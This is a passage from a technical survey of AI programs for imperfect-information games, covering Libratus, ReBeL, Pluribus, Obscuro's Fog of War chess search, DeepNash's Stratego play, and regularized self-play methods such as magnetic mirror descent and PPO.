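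In the early rounds, Libratus still had to round bets to sizes in its blueprint. During its match against humans, it recorded which first-round bet sizes its opponents used most and how far each was from a size in the blueprint. Each night it chose three sizes and began calculating responses to them. If a calculation had progressed far enough by morning, Libratus added the response to the blueprint. It used the opponents' bets mainly to find gaps in the blueprint, rather than to learn how they played, so most of the added responses would also help against other players.

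In January 2017, Libratus played four specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. The match lasted 120,000 hands over 20 days, with a prize pool of $200,000. Each player was guaranteed $20,000, and the rest depended on how much better they did than the weakest of the four. Libratus won by 147 mbb/g. Brown and Sandholm calculate that luck alone would produce a win that large about twice in 10,000 matches, if the hands are independent. Libratus also beat each player individually, but its lead over Kim was only about 29 mbb/g, which could easily be due to luck.

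### ReBeL: learning from states that include the ranges

DeepStack's network learned from random situations, many of which would never occur in a sensible game. Brown and colleagues compare this to learning Go by placing stones on the board at random. Their 2020 program ReBeL instead learns by playing against itself, as AlphaZero does in chess and Go.

ReBeL searches over positions like those in the imaginary card game with a referee, which combine the public information with both players' ranges. Researchers call such a position a *public belief state*. In the card game, one action specifies the probabilities of folding, calling and raising with each of 52 cards, which makes 156 numbers. Because each public belief state has a definite value, a program can learn that value from self-play and use it in a search. ReBeL trains its network by repeating these steps until the hand ends:

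1. Build a subgame that extends a few moves beyond the current public belief state.
2. Solve it with CFR, using the network's estimates where the search stops.
3. Add the values found for the starting state to the network's training data.
4. Pick one CFR iteration at random, follow its strategies to the edge of the subgame, and start again from there.

One player also makes some random moves, so that the network learns about states that good play would avoid. Picking a random iteration trains the network on the ranges that arise while CFR is still running. In a shortened form of hold'em, self-play brought ReBeL about as close to equilibrium as 125 iterations of CFR on the full game, while a network trained on random ranges learned nothing useful.

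ReBeL can also play safely without opt-out payoffs. In the version of rock-paper-scissors where scissors doubles the stakes, if player 2 assumes that player 1 chooses rock with probability 0.4001 and paper with probability 0.3999, the best response is to play paper every time. An opponent who expected this would play scissors. ReBeL instead stops CFR at a random iteration and assumes that both players are following the strategies from that iteration. It may play only rock in a particular game, but this is safe if it does so in 40% of games, because the opponent can't predict which iteration it will pick. Brown and colleagues prove that the resulting play is close to equilibrium on average if the network is accurate enough.

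ReBeL beat Dong Kim by 165 mbb/g over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69, and never took more than five seconds to make a decision. It also beat Slumbot by 45 mbb/g, with a standard deviation of 5. Training used up to 128 machines with eight graphics processors each. Brown and colleagues didn't release the poker code because ReBeL can quickly adapt to any number of chips, which would make it useful for cheating.

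### Student of Games: the same method for chess and poker

In chess, each range contains only one possibility, so a program that searches over public belief states can in principle play chess too. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a single algorithm for chess, Go, no-limit hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a fugitive whose position they see only in certain rounds.

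Student of Games combines DeepStack's continual re-solving with learning from self-play. Its search alternates between running CFR on the part of the game it has explored and adding new states that simulated play reaches. The search has no fixed depth, so it can go deeper along the more relevant lines of play.

In no-limit hold'em, Student of Games beat Slumbot by 7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a 95% margin of error of 3 thousandths. In Scotland Yard, it won 55% of games against PimBot, the best previous program, even though PimBot ran 10 million simulations for each search and Student of Games ran 400. In Go, it won only two of 400 games against AlphaZero. Schmid and colleagues suspect that CFR is less efficient than AlphaZero's search when nothing is hidden.

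Student of Games also has to list every private situation that the public information allows. This is feasible in hold'em, but not in a game such as Fog of War chess.

### Faster search in 2026

Li and Huang (2026), in *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, speed up the search. They divide each CFR iteration into seven stages and use several processor cores to update different information sets at the same time, while a graphics processor runs the neural network for all the states where the search stops. Each iteration gives the same results as an ordinary CFR iteration.

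One test of the new program used a no-limit hold'em subgame with about two million information sets and more than a billion histories. After the flop, an iteration took 47 to 54 milliseconds on one desktop computer, compared with 160 to 181 on a single core. At the faster speed, the program can run about 100 iterations in five seconds. Libratus needed a supercomputer during its match. On a smaller subgame from the last betting round, the new program's exploitability was about one-seventh that of the open-source solver PokerRL after the same amount of time. These tests did not measure results in matches.

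Gravel, another method from 2026, searches over public belief states and uses *regularization* in place of opt-out payoffs or ReBeL's random iterations. Regularization smooths the functions involved, which avoids sudden jumps in the values like those in Coin Toss. In no-limit hold'em, Gravel did significantly better against Slumbot than ReBeL or Student of Games did, with a tenth of the training samples and 1/32 of the search budget.

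### Pluribus and the six-player game

Libratus always searched to the end of the hand, so searching during the first half required too much computation, as Brown and colleagues explain in their 2018 paper on depth-limited solving. They instead stopped the search earlier and let the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the hand. Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm introduced in 2019, extends this to six-player no-limit hold'em by giving every player such a choice. It defeated elite human players without a neural network to estimate values. However, its designers had to compute strong blueprints in advance, and each additional strategy that players can choose from makes the search slower.

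Pluribus had no guarantee like the ones for two-player programs. With more players, even an exact equilibrium strategy can lose, as in Gibson's game of heads and tails. Safe re-solving also depends on having only two players, because then the program loses whatever its opponent gains. With three players, re-solving can move winnings from one opponent to another.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, give an example. Player 1 chooses between an old and a new action, player 2 stays or leaves, and player 3 has no decision to make. The payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 are:

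| | Player 2 stays | Player 2 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 uses the old action | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Player 1 uses the new action | 0, −1, +1 | −1, 0, +1 |

In the blueprint, player 1 uses the old action and player 2 stays, and neither can gain by changing. Suppose re-solving leads player 1 to use the new action instead. Player 2 now loses 1 by staying and could avoid the loss by leaving, so the strategies are no longer in equilibrium. Checking only player 1's payoff and the most player 2 can get would not reveal this, because both are still 0. The only sign is that player 3's payoff has risen.

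Li and Huang measure this with the *best-response gap*, the most that any single player could gain by changing strategy. It rises from 0 to 1 in the example. They prove that when one player re-solves a subgame, the increase in the gap is at most

A + ε + M + Θ,

where

- A is the most that the re-solving player could gain in the subgame against opponents who follow the blueprint
- ε is the part of that gain that the new strategy fails to collect
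- M is the total amount by which the opponents' best responses in the subgame can earn more than their blueprint values, weighted by counterfactual reach probability
- Θ limits how much re-solving can change the players' combined payoff, and is zero in poker if the house takes no fee.

In the example, M is 1 because of player 3 and the other terms are 0, so the bound equals the actual increase.

The theorem lets the program check a new strategy after calculating it, and keep the blueprint if the gap could increase too much, but it doesn't guarantee that re-solving will be safe. Li and Huang tested the check on three-player versions of Kuhn and Leduc poker. They called a change harmful if it increased the gap by more than 0.02 antes, and accepted a change only if a version of their bound was at most 0.02 antes.

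| Re-solving method | Kuhn: harmful | Kuhn: accepted | Leduc: harmful | Leduc: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the blueprint | 80% | 5% | 12% | 80% |
| Standard opt-out game | 29% | 41% | 2% | 86% |
| Opt-out game weighted by all players' ranges | 20% | 43% | 2% | 87% |

The check rejected every harmful change and many harmless ones. With the standard opt-out game, for example, 71% of the changes in Kuhn poker were harmless, but the check accepted only 41%. The standard method does poorly with three players partly because it weights possible deals by chance and the re-solving player's own strategy, whereas each opponent's beliefs also depend on what the other opponent has done. Weighting by everyone's ranges, as Pluribus does, helped somewhat in Kuhn poker. In a six-player version of Kuhn poker, the check took 27 seconds, while the re-solving took 170 minutes.

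Li and Huang suggest adding the check to programs like Pluribus, but their theorem covers only searches that continue to the end of the game. If a search stops earlier, the check could underestimate the danger, because an opponent's best response might not be among the strategies the program used to estimate the remaining values. Li and Huang call this the main open problem.

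## Fog of War chess: searching when shared knowledge is too large to list

The poker programs in the last section rely on covering every pair of hands the two players might hold. Two-player hold'em has about 1.6 million such pairs, which a computer can easily store. In Fog of War chess, the corresponding list can have more than 10¹⁸ entries.

Fog of War chess, also called dark chess, uses the ordinary board and pieces, but players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. A player whose pawn is blocked knows that something is in the way, but not what. A player wins by capturing the opposing king, and it is legal to leave one's own king under attack. Because check is not announced, a player can do this without noticing and lose the game.

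*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, a program that beat the top-ranked human player at Fog of War chess. Obscuro finds its moves by searching during play, without a blueprint for the whole game. In its matches against people, it ran on an ordinary six-core desktop.

### How nine small doubts connect two openings

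Something is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In hold'em, the bets and shared cards are common knowledge. A *common-knowledge set* contains all the histories consistent with the common knowledge. The safe search methods used in poker start from the whole set.

In *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, Zhang and Sandholm (2021) use a number game to show how large a common-knowledge set can become. Chance picks a number from 1 to 100. Player 1 learns only which of the pairs 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and so on contains it, and player 2 learns only which of 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and so on contains it. If the number is 4, player 1 knows that it is 4 or 5, and player 2 knows that it is 3 or 4. Both know that it isn't 90. But player 1 has to allow for a player 2 who has seen 5–6, and that player 2 would have to allow for a player 1 who has seen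 6–7. Such chains reach every number from 1 to 100, so the common-knowledge set contains all of them, although each player has narrowed the number down to two.

The same thing happens in chess after two moves by each side. In one of Zhang and Sandholm's examples, White has moved knights to c3 and h3, and Black has moved pawns to g5 and d5. (Letters give the column from White's left, and numbers give the row from White's side.) In the other, White has moved a knight to f3 and a pawn to h3, and Black has moved a pawn to e5 and the queen to h4. The two games have no moves in common.

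In the first position, White's knights see both black pawns, so White knows the whole board. Black can see the knight on h3 but not the one on c3, so as far as Black knows, White might have moved the king's pawn one square instead. In that case White would not see the pawn on d5, and might think that Black had moved a pawn to c5. Continuing this way gives a chain of positions, each of which a player in the previous position could not rule out. The shortest chain to the second position has nine links. The statement "the second position is not on the board" therefore stays true with "everyone knows that" in front of it up to eight times, but not nine.

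To estimate how large these sets can get, Zhang and Sandholm imagine that all sixteen pawns are locked together in the middle of the board, while both players rearrange their other pieces on the three rows behind. One bishop has 12 light squares to choose from and the other has 12 dark ones. That leaves 22 squares for the queen, 21 for the king, 190 pairs of squares for the knights and 153 for the rooks:

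12 × 12 × 22 × 21 × 190 × 153 ≈ 1.9 × 10⁹.

An opponent who sees none of this has an information set of nearly two billion positions. The common-knowledge set contains every combination of the two players' arrangements, or about 4 × 10¹⁸ positions. Information sets rarely get this large in real games, because players try to find out where the enemy pieces are. In a sample of 1,000 games, Obscuro had to consider 17,264 possible positions on average.

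### Dropping positions that the opponent has ruled out

*Knowledge-limited subgame solving*, which Zhang and Sandholm introduced in 2021, stops following the chain after a few steps. In the number game, if player 1 has seen 4–5, player 1 keeps 3, 4, 5 and 6, because player 2 might consider any of them possible. Player 1 ignores all the other numbers, knowing that player 2 has ruled them out.

This can make a strategy much worse. Suppose player 1 privately draws a random number from 1 to 100. Both players then choose heads or tails, and player 2 wins a point from player 1 if the choices match and loses one otherwise. The number has no effect on the payoffs. Player 1's blueprint chooses heads 52% of the time, so player 2 can always choose heads and win an average of 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 points per game.

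Player 1 sees the number 37 and re-solves for that number alone, treating the strategy for the other 99 as fixed. Because player 1 chooses heads too often overall, the best available correction is to choose tails every time the number is 37. This reduces the overall rate of heads to 0.99 × 52% = 51.48%. But the same reasoning applies to every other number, so a player 1 who re-solves in every game always chooses tails, and loses every game to an opponent who also always chooses tails.

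Saving each solution in the blueprint and using it only in later games would avoid the problem, since each new calculation would then take the earlier corrections into account. Kubicek and colleagues instead penalize moving away from the blueprint. This limits how far a strategy can shift even in knowledge-limited search, where opt-out payoffs alone do not give enough protection.

In practice the failure seems to be rare. Zhang and Sandholm tested their 2021 method on nine versions of small games such as Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and liar's dice, starting from deliberately flawed blueprints. Exploitability fell in all nine, including from 0.0124 to 0.0015 in Kuhn poker, where payoffs range from −1 to 1. It rose only in a separate test, from 0.0013 to 0.0098. That test used the number game with the overlapping pairs, with the players also choosing heads or tails.

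They also argue that re-solving is less risky for Obscuro than for a program with a good blueprint, because Obscuro starts only from the strategy left over from its previous move. That strategy may rest on only a few moves of lookahead, so re-solving will usually improve it. Weiming Liu and colleagues published a safe version of knowledge-limited solving in 2023, but Zhang and Sandholm decided against using it because it keeps the new strategy close to the old one and drops positions that Obscuro needs for long bluffs. These are reasons to expect good play, but they don't guarantee it.

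### From possible positions to a move

On each turn, Obscuro does the following:

1. It lists every position that fits what it has seen so far.
2. It takes the search tree left over from its previous move. If fewer than 256 positions in the tree could be the real one, it adds others from the list at random. For each addition, it assumes that the opponent knows the exact position.
3. It drops the positions that it knows the opponent has ruled out.
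4. It solves the remaining game with predictive CFR+, using the values from its previous search as opt-out payoffs.
5. Meanwhile, it extends the tree where further search looks useful. To choose a place, it simulates a game in which one player follows the current strategy and the other also tries neglected moves. The players swap these roles each time.
6. When time runs out, it stops extending the tree, runs predictive CFR+ a little longer and chooses a move.

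With five seconds per move, the tree contains about a million nodes and looks about eleven moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately.

Obscuro evaluates the positions at the edge of the search tree with Stockfish, a program for ordinary chess, which gives each position a single value as if both players could see the whole board. This is unsound because, with hidden information, a position's value also depends on the players' ranges, as Coin Toss showed. Zhang and Sandholm argued in 2021 that the error matters less in Fog of War chess, because the value depends mainly on which pieces each side has left, and both players know which pieces those are. Searching deeper also makes the result depend less on Stockfish's estimates.

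The estimates still matter a great deal. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced Stockfish with a simple formula that counts pieces and visible squares, the original Obscuro scored 81.9% against the simplified version, counting a draw as half a win. But the simplified version still scored 55.0% against their 2021 program, which did use Stockfish, so the improved search more than made up for the weaker evaluation.

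### A bishop with an imaginary defender

In one of Obscuro's games against itself, White captures a piece on d6 with a bishop, even though White knows that Black can take the bishop. Black would have to recapture with the queen and cannot see where the white queen is. If it is on d1, it defends the bishop, and Black would lose a queen for a bishop. The white queen is somewhere else, so the capture is a bluff, but Black can't safely take the bishop.

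To find this move, Obscuro has to compute what it would do if its queen were on d1, even though the queen isn't there. Poker programs do something similar when they plan for hands they don't hold. The 2021 program left its earlier plan for such positions unchanged. Obscuro computes a new strategy for them along with the rest of the tree, and can keep them in the tree for many moves. Obscuro scored 58.0% in 1,000 games against a version without this feature.

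Hidden information also let Obscuro win from a lost position against the top-ranked player. It was a piece behind when it moved its queen from g8 to g1, then a1, a7 and a8, leaving its own king undefended. The human could have stopped the attack easily, or captured Obscuro's king, but didn't anticipate the attack, and Obscuro captured the human's king first.

### The matches

Zhang and Sandholm's 2021 program lost 9–1 to Luis Chan, then the highest-rated player on chess.com. It often gained an early advantage but lost it in the endgame by playing too pessimistically. Obscuro beat that program with 834 wins, 33 draws and 133 losses, a score of 85.1%.

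Obscuro then played 117 games against people with chess.com ratings from 1450 to 2006. Each side had three minutes plus two seconds per move, the most popular setting for the game. Zhang and Sandholm excluded 17 games because of disconnections, early departures or opponents who were clearly losing on purpose. Obscuro won 97 of the remaining 100 games and lost three.

The last opponent was the player at the top of the chess.com list in August 2024, with a rating of 2318. Obscuro won 16–4 over two days of ten games each, with a night in between for the human to study the first ten. Two equally strong players would produce a result at least this one-sided, in either direction, only 1.2% of the time. Twenty games are too few to measure the advantage precisely, and the result is consistent with a true winning rate from about 56% to 94%. The match also covers only fast games against one person.

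### Why less randomness helped

Obscuro's search gives a probability for each move. Before choosing a move, Obscuro removes some of the randomness, a step researchers call *purification*. It mixes among at most three moves, all of which must have kept a probability above zero throughout the second half of its thinking time. It mixes only when the new strategy looks safe, meaning that it gives the opponent no more than the opt-out payoffs anywhere. Otherwise it plays the move with the highest probability.

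Obscuro scored 70.2% over 1,000 games against a version of itself that could mix among any number of moves, whether or not the strategy looked safe. That version also ignored moves whose probability had dropped to zero in the second half. Zhang and Sandholm switched off four techniques one at a time, and removing purification made the largest difference.

A program can improve by becoming more predictable, even in a game that rewards unpredictability. In an exact equilibrium, all the moves a player mixes have the same expected payoff against an equilibrium opponent, as bluffing and checking with a Jack do in Kuhn poker, so dropping some of them does no harm against that opponent. In an approximate solution, a move may have a small probability only because of an error, and in chess that move may lose a queen. Zhang and Sandholm's sample games lasted 58 moves on average. A program that gave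 a losing move a 2% probability on every turn would play at least one in 1 − 0.98⁵⁸ = 69% of games of that length.

Errors of this kind are likely in Obscuro because it plays the latest strategy from predictive CFR+, and that strategy's probabilities fluctuate from one iteration to the next. Zhang and Sandholm measured how far these strategies were from equilibrium within the search tree and found a typical gap of about half a pawn.

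Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012), in *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, introduced purification for poker programs that solve simplified games. One version of their example has these payoffs for player 1:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If player 1 solves a smaller game that leaves out R, the equilibrium strategy is to choose U one third of the time and D two thirds. In the full game, player 2 should always choose R. Player 1's mix then earns 1/3 × (−4) + 2/3 × (−1) = −2, while always choosing D, the more likely action, earns −1. Player 1 included U to do well against L, which a good opponent never chooses in the full game. Ganzfried and colleagues also show that purification can do just as much harm in other games.

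In the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, they entered two no-limit programs that differed only in how they reduced randomness. One always chose its most likely action, and the other dropped only actions with a probability below 15%. The first beat the second by 80 mbb/g and won its event. But this doesn't tell us which was harder to exploit. For limit hold'em, where they could calculate exploitability exactly, they compared several cutoffs for one of their own programs and one from the University of Alberta. The results, in mbb/g, were:

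| Actions dropped | Their program | Alberta program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 464 | 235 |
| Below 5% | 326 | 244 |
| Below 15% | 318 | 259 |
| Below 25% | 335 | 278 |
| All but the most likely | 350 | 437 |

Their own program did best with a moderate cutoff, because a program that randomizes too little reveals too much about its cards, while one that randomizes too much copies errors from the simplified game. Every increase in the cutoff made the Alberta program play worse, perhaps because it had solved a more detailed game and had fewer errors to remove.

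### Why some randomness has to stay

A poker player who never randomises still has hidden cards, and in von Neumann and Morgenstern's model the deal alone provides enough uncertainty for bluffing to work. In Fog of War chess nothing is dealt, so everything hidden from a player results from the opponent's choices. An opponent who knew a player's pure strategy could therefore predict every move, and would effectively be playing ordinary chess against someone who still could not see the whole board.

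The need to randomise can arise on the second move. Suppose White begins by moving a pawn to c4 and Black replies with a pawn to d5, which opens a diagonal from a4 to the black king. White can move the queen to a4, where Black can't see it, and capture the king on the next turn unless Black blocks the diagonal. White can also move a knight to c3 and attack the pawn on d5. Black has no reply that deals with both threats. If White always moved the queen, Black would know to block. Obscuro usually moves the knight and occasionally the queen, which wins White almost a pawn on average.

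This is probably why Obscuro, playing Black, moves a pawn to d5 on its first turn in only 0.9% of games. Of the 10,000 games it played against itself, ten ended within six moves, and in all ten one side failed to guard against a queen attack like this one. Zhang and Sandholm think most or all of these games may be consistent with optimal play, because guarding against every possible attack would mean giving up too much.

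Randomness can even protect a king with no other pieces. If the king has two adjacent safe squares, it can pick one at random and then alternate between them. An enemy king that comes close enough to attack will lose half the time, so the defender gets at least a draw on average against a lone king. In ordinary chess, a king and rook can always beat a lone king, but *Fog of War Chess* (2026) shows that they cannot guarantee a win when the players can't see the whole board.

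The 70.2% result therefore shows that purification removes serious errors, but not how predictable Obscuro can be before an opponent could exploit it, because its opponent in that test was another version of itself that did not try to learn its habits. Obscuro is also somewhat less predictable than the limit of three moves suggests, because small differences in processor speed make each search stop at a slightly different iteration. Over 10,000 games, it opened with at least six different moves as White.

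### A strong player that does not search

In *Field-Time Transformers*, Fan and Farina (2026) trained a neural network to play Fog of War chess by having it play against itself. The network tracks what the player has seen on each of the 64 squares over time and chooses a move without searching. Zhang and Sandholm have not published Obscuro's code, so Fan and Farina rebuilt its search from the description in the Obscuro paper.

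The network scored 59.6% (±2 points) against the rebuilt search with a million nodes, about the size of Obscuro's tree at five seconds per move. It also scored above 50% against every other size tested, from 1,000 nodes to three million. The original Obscuro might be stronger than the rebuilt version, but extra thinking time would probably not help it much. In Zhang and Sandholm's tests, Obscuro with sixteen seconds per move scored only 52.3% against Obscuro with eight.

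## Stratego and learning without counterfactual weights

Before each move, Obscuro lists every position that fits its observations. No program could make such a list in Stratego, where each player arranges 40 pieces with their ranks hidden from the opponent. When one piece attacks another, both players reveal the ranks and the weaker piece leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the enemy flag.

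Each side has 8 scouts, 6 bombs, 5 miners, 4 sergeants, 4 lieutenants, 4 captains, 3 majors, 2 colonels and one each of the flag, spy, general and marshal. The number of ways to arrange them is

40! / (8! × 6! × 5! × 4! × 4! × 4! × 3! × 2!) ≈ 1.4 × 10³³.

The two players' set-ups can therefore combine in about 2 × 10⁶⁶ ways, compared with 1.6 million pairs of hands in two-player hold'em, a ratio of about 10⁶⁰. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* gives the same ratio and puts the number of possible states at 10⁵³⁵ for Stratego and 10¹⁶⁴ for hold'em.

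DeepStack and ReBeL give their networks a probability for every private hand a player might hold. The equivalent list for one Stratego player would have 10³³ entries at the start of the game. The list gets shorter as pieces fight, but a game can last hundreds of moves, and much of the information stays hidden for most of the game.

Moving a piece also reveals that it isn't a bomb or the flag, because those can't move. If every set-up were equally likely, each of a player's 40 pieces would start with a 7/40 (17.5%) chance of being a bomb or the flag. Once the player has moved ten different pieces, the chance for each of the others rises to 7/30, or about 23%.

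### DeepNash

Stratego programs had barely got beyond amateur level before Google DeepMind (2022) announced DeepNash, which reached the all-time top three among human experts on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform. DeepNash chooses its moves without search, using a neural network that takes the board and the earlier moves as input and outputs a probability for each action. It learned these probabilities by playing against itself, in 5.5 billion games according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's new game AI is set to be a game changer*.

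DeepNash varies its set-ups so that opponents can't learn where to expect its flag. It also leaves some pieces unmoved for a long time, so opponents can't rule out that they are bombs. In one game that Google DeepMind describes, it chased a colonel with a scout, one of the weakest pieces. The human mistook the scout for the marshal, tried to ambush it with the spy, and lost the spy. In another game, DeepNash gave up a major and a colonel early, and in the process found the opponent's marshal, general, a colonel and two majors. It was behind in pieces but estimated its chance of winning at 70%, and it won.

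The bluff with the scout follows the same logic as betting a Jack in Kuhn poker. It works only if DeepNash also chases colonels with strong pieces often enough. Nobody programmed how often it should do this, so it had to learn the frequency through self-play, and simple forms of self-play are bad at that.

### How self-play goes round in circles

Suppose a learner plays rock-paper-scissors against a copy of itself, and shifts probability after each update toward the moves that do well against its current strategy. It starts with 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. Against this mix, rock earns 0, paper 0.25 and scissors −0.25. A simple update multiplies each probability by e raised to the power of the move's payoff, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

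- rock: 0.50 × e⁰ = 0.500
- paper: 0.25 × e^0.25 = 0.321
- scissors: 0.25 × e^−0.25 = 0.195

After rescaling, the new strategy is 49% rock, 32% paper and 19% scissors. Paper keeps gaining until it is the most common move, which makes scissors win more often than it loses. Scissors then becomes more common, which helps rock in the same way. With each cycle, the strategy moves farther from the equal mix.

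CFR handles this by averaging its strategies, but a neural network has no table of probabilities to average. A program would have to store many old networks or train another one to imitate their average, so it helps if the latest strategy converges without averaging.

### Magnetic mirror descent

*Magnetic mirror descent* (MMD), which Samuel Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this by adding two penalties. Rudolph and colleagues give the update as

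πₜ₊₁ = argmax over π of: Σ π(a) q(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ).

π(a) is the probability of action a, and q(a) is the payoff of a against the opponent's current strategy. KL(π, ρ) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, Σ π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)), which is zero when the two strategies are the same and grows as they differ more. The first penalty keeps the new strategy near a fixed reference strategy ρ, called the "magnet". The second keeps it near the last strategy πₜ. A larger η weakens this second penalty and allows larger steps.

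Setting the derivative to zero gives a formula for the new probabilities:

πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ [πₜ(a) × ρ(a)^(αη) × e^(ηq(a))]^(1/(1 + αη)).

With α = 0 and η = 1, this is the simple update above, so the second penalty alone doesn't stop the cycling. Now let the reference be the equal mix and set α = 1/4. The factor ρ(a) is the same for every move and drops out, so the only change is that the learner raises 0.500, 0.321 and 0.195 to the power 1/1.25 = 0.8 before rescaling. This gives 46% rock, 32% paper and 22% scissors, slightly closer to the equal mix than before. Repeating both updates produces the following strategies, listed as rock, paper and scissors:

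| Updates | Without the magnet | Exploitability | With the magnet | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 21%, 61%, 18% | 0.40 | 28%, 45%, 27% | 0.17 |
| 9 | 14%, 10%, 76% | 0.65 | 33%, 27%, 40% | 0.13 |
| 14 | 87%, 7%, 7% | 0.80 | 36%, 35%, 29% | 0.08 |
| 20 | 5%, 93%, 2% | 0.89 | 32%, 32%, 36% | 0.04 |

Near the equal mix, the payoffs push the strategy at right angles to the line back to that mix. Each such step increases the distance from the equal mix, measured in the logarithms of the probabilities, by about 15%. The magnet then reduces that distance by 20%, so the strategy spirals inward.

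The equal mix is a convenient magnet here because it is also the equilibrium. In the version where scissors doubles the stakes, the equilibrium is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors, and the magnet pulls the learner away from it. With α = 1/4 and η = 1/2, the strategy settles at about 43% rock, 36% paper and 21% scissors, and loses 0.05 points per round to an opponent who always plays rock. Cutting α to a tenth would reduce the loss to about 0.004, but the learner would need much smaller steps to avoid spiralling outward.

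DeepNash's learning method, *Regularised Nash Dynamics* (R-NaD), deals with this by moving the magnet. It lets the strategy settle, makes the result the new magnet, and repeats. In the example, the second round settles at about 41%, 40% and 19%, and the exploitability falls from 0.05 to 0.02.

### What counterfactual weights cost when games are sampled

Counterfactual weights let CFR learn about branches that the player avoids. A program that learns from sampled games reaches those branches only by sometimes sampling unpopular actions, and it must use an *importance weight* to correct for how rarely it does so. Suppose reaching an information set requires ten specific actions, and the program chooses each one half the time. If the opponent and chance allow it, the program gets there in about one game out of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. To keep the average right, it must multiply the result of that game by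 1,024 and count the others as zero.

The standard deviation of this estimate is about 32 times the payoff being estimated. After forty such decisions, the weight would be about a trillion. In a table, such numbers can average out over many iterations, but a neural network has to fit a function to a signal that is almost always zero and occasionally enormous. Rudolph and colleagues identify this as the main weakness of the most direct deep-learning version of CFR. A later version, ESCHER, avoids the weights but has to gather its data by playing all actions equally often, so its data may include too few examples of the situations that matter in good play.

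*Policy gradient* methods don't make the correction. They play games with the current strategy and adjust the network so that actions that turned out better than average become more likely. They learn most about the situations they reach most often, which depends partly on the player's own strategy.

The magnet helps with the remaining branches by keeping some probability on every action. If the reference is an equal mix, then once play settles, an action that earns d less than another is e^(−d/α) times as likely. For the Kuhn poker player who avoids checking a King because of a plan to fold it afterward, betting is worth 2.5 chips more than checking. With α = 1/2, the player would still check about 0.7% of the time, which is enough to learn eventually that calling with the King wins two chips, although the learning may be slow.

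### Seven thousand training runs

When the reference is the equal mix, the magnet's penalty is the same as a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random a strategy is. Researchers have long added such bonuses to policy gradient methods to encourage exploration. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), one of the most common of these methods, also limits how much each update can change the strategy. Rudolph and colleagues therefore suspected that a properly tuned PPO would work about as well as MMD.

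Many papers had reported that PPO does poorly in games with hidden information. Rudolph and colleagues suggest several reasons to doubt those results. Researchers have little incentive to tune a method they are trying to beat, and those who expect PPO to fail may stop tuning it early. The best settings also use a larger entropy bonus than is normal in single-player problems. Tuning by head-to-head matches makes good settings harder to find, because a change that beats one opponent can lose to another.

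They settled on five games that are large but still allow an exact calculation of exploitability:

- *Liar's dice*, in which each player rolls two five-sided dice in private, and the players make rising claims about all four dice until one challenges the other.
- *Phantom tic-tac-toe*, in which players can't see each other's marks and discover one only by trying to use the same square.
- *Dark hex*, which hides moves in the same way in a game about connecting opposite sides of a 3 × 3 board.
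- "Abrupt" versions of the last two, in which trying an occupied square ends the player's turn.

The liar's dice game has 52.4 million information sets, and the two abrupt games have 23.3 and 27.3 million. Leduc poker, which researchers often use for such tests, has 936. A method can do well at Leduc by getting a few hundred decisions exactly right, but in the larger games it has to play reasonably in situations it did not encounter in training.

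The comparison covered 350 combinations of settings and took more than 345,000 processor hours. It included three policy gradient methods (MMD, PPO and PPG, a variant of PPO) and four methods designed for hidden information (ESCHER, R-NaD and two that repeatedly train best responses to earlier strategies). None of the four outperformed the policy gradient methods.

ESCHER was the only CFR-based method among the seven, so the result is weaker evidence about CFR-based deep learning in general than one might expect from the number of runs. The comparison also covered only methods that learn from sampled play without a model of the rules, so it provides no evidence about CFR with tables or programs that run CFR in a search during play.

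### The noise that remains

*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* describes a separate noise problem in policy gradient methods. To adjust an action's probability, the learner needs the action's *advantage*, which is how much more the action earns than the strategy earns on average. This is the action's regret without the counterfactual weight. PPO usually calculates it with *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which combines a network's estimates of how good each state is with the changes in those estimates during the rest of the game.

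The paper's example is matching pennies, in which player 1 wins a point if both players choose the same side of a coin and loses one otherwise. Player 2 chooses each side half the time, so heads has an advantage of 0 for player 1. But in any single game, player 2's choice makes the result +1 or −1. With the example's setting, GAE gives an advantage of +1 or −1 every time, even if the network's estimates are perfect.

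This noise shrinks during training in a game like chess, because good players stop randomising, but it persists in games with hidden information because players randomise even in equilibrium.

The proposed remedy is to have a network estimate the value of every action. The learner can then average over player 2's possible actions, weighted by their probabilities under player 2's strategy, instead of relying on the one action player 2 took. In matching pennies, the two results cancel and the estimate is 0, which is correct. The network that makes these estimates receives both players' hidden information, which is allowed because this network is used only in training. The network that chooses the actions receives only the information a player would have.

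In liar's dice and the two abrupt games, the new method was more than 15% less exploitable than tuned versions of PPO, MMD and PPG, while using about 5% more computation. It also beat the previous best program at Dou Dizhu, a three-player Chinese card game. In no-limit hold'em, it won 33 ± 19 mbb/g against Slumbot over a million hands. It had trained for 63 hours on four graphics processors and used no search. The paper doesn't present this as a decisive win, but few researchers would have expected a plain policy gradient method to break even a few years earlier.

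So the failure of GAE shows an avoidable source of error in how policy gradient methods are usually run, and isn't evidence against those methods in general.

### Where CFR still does better

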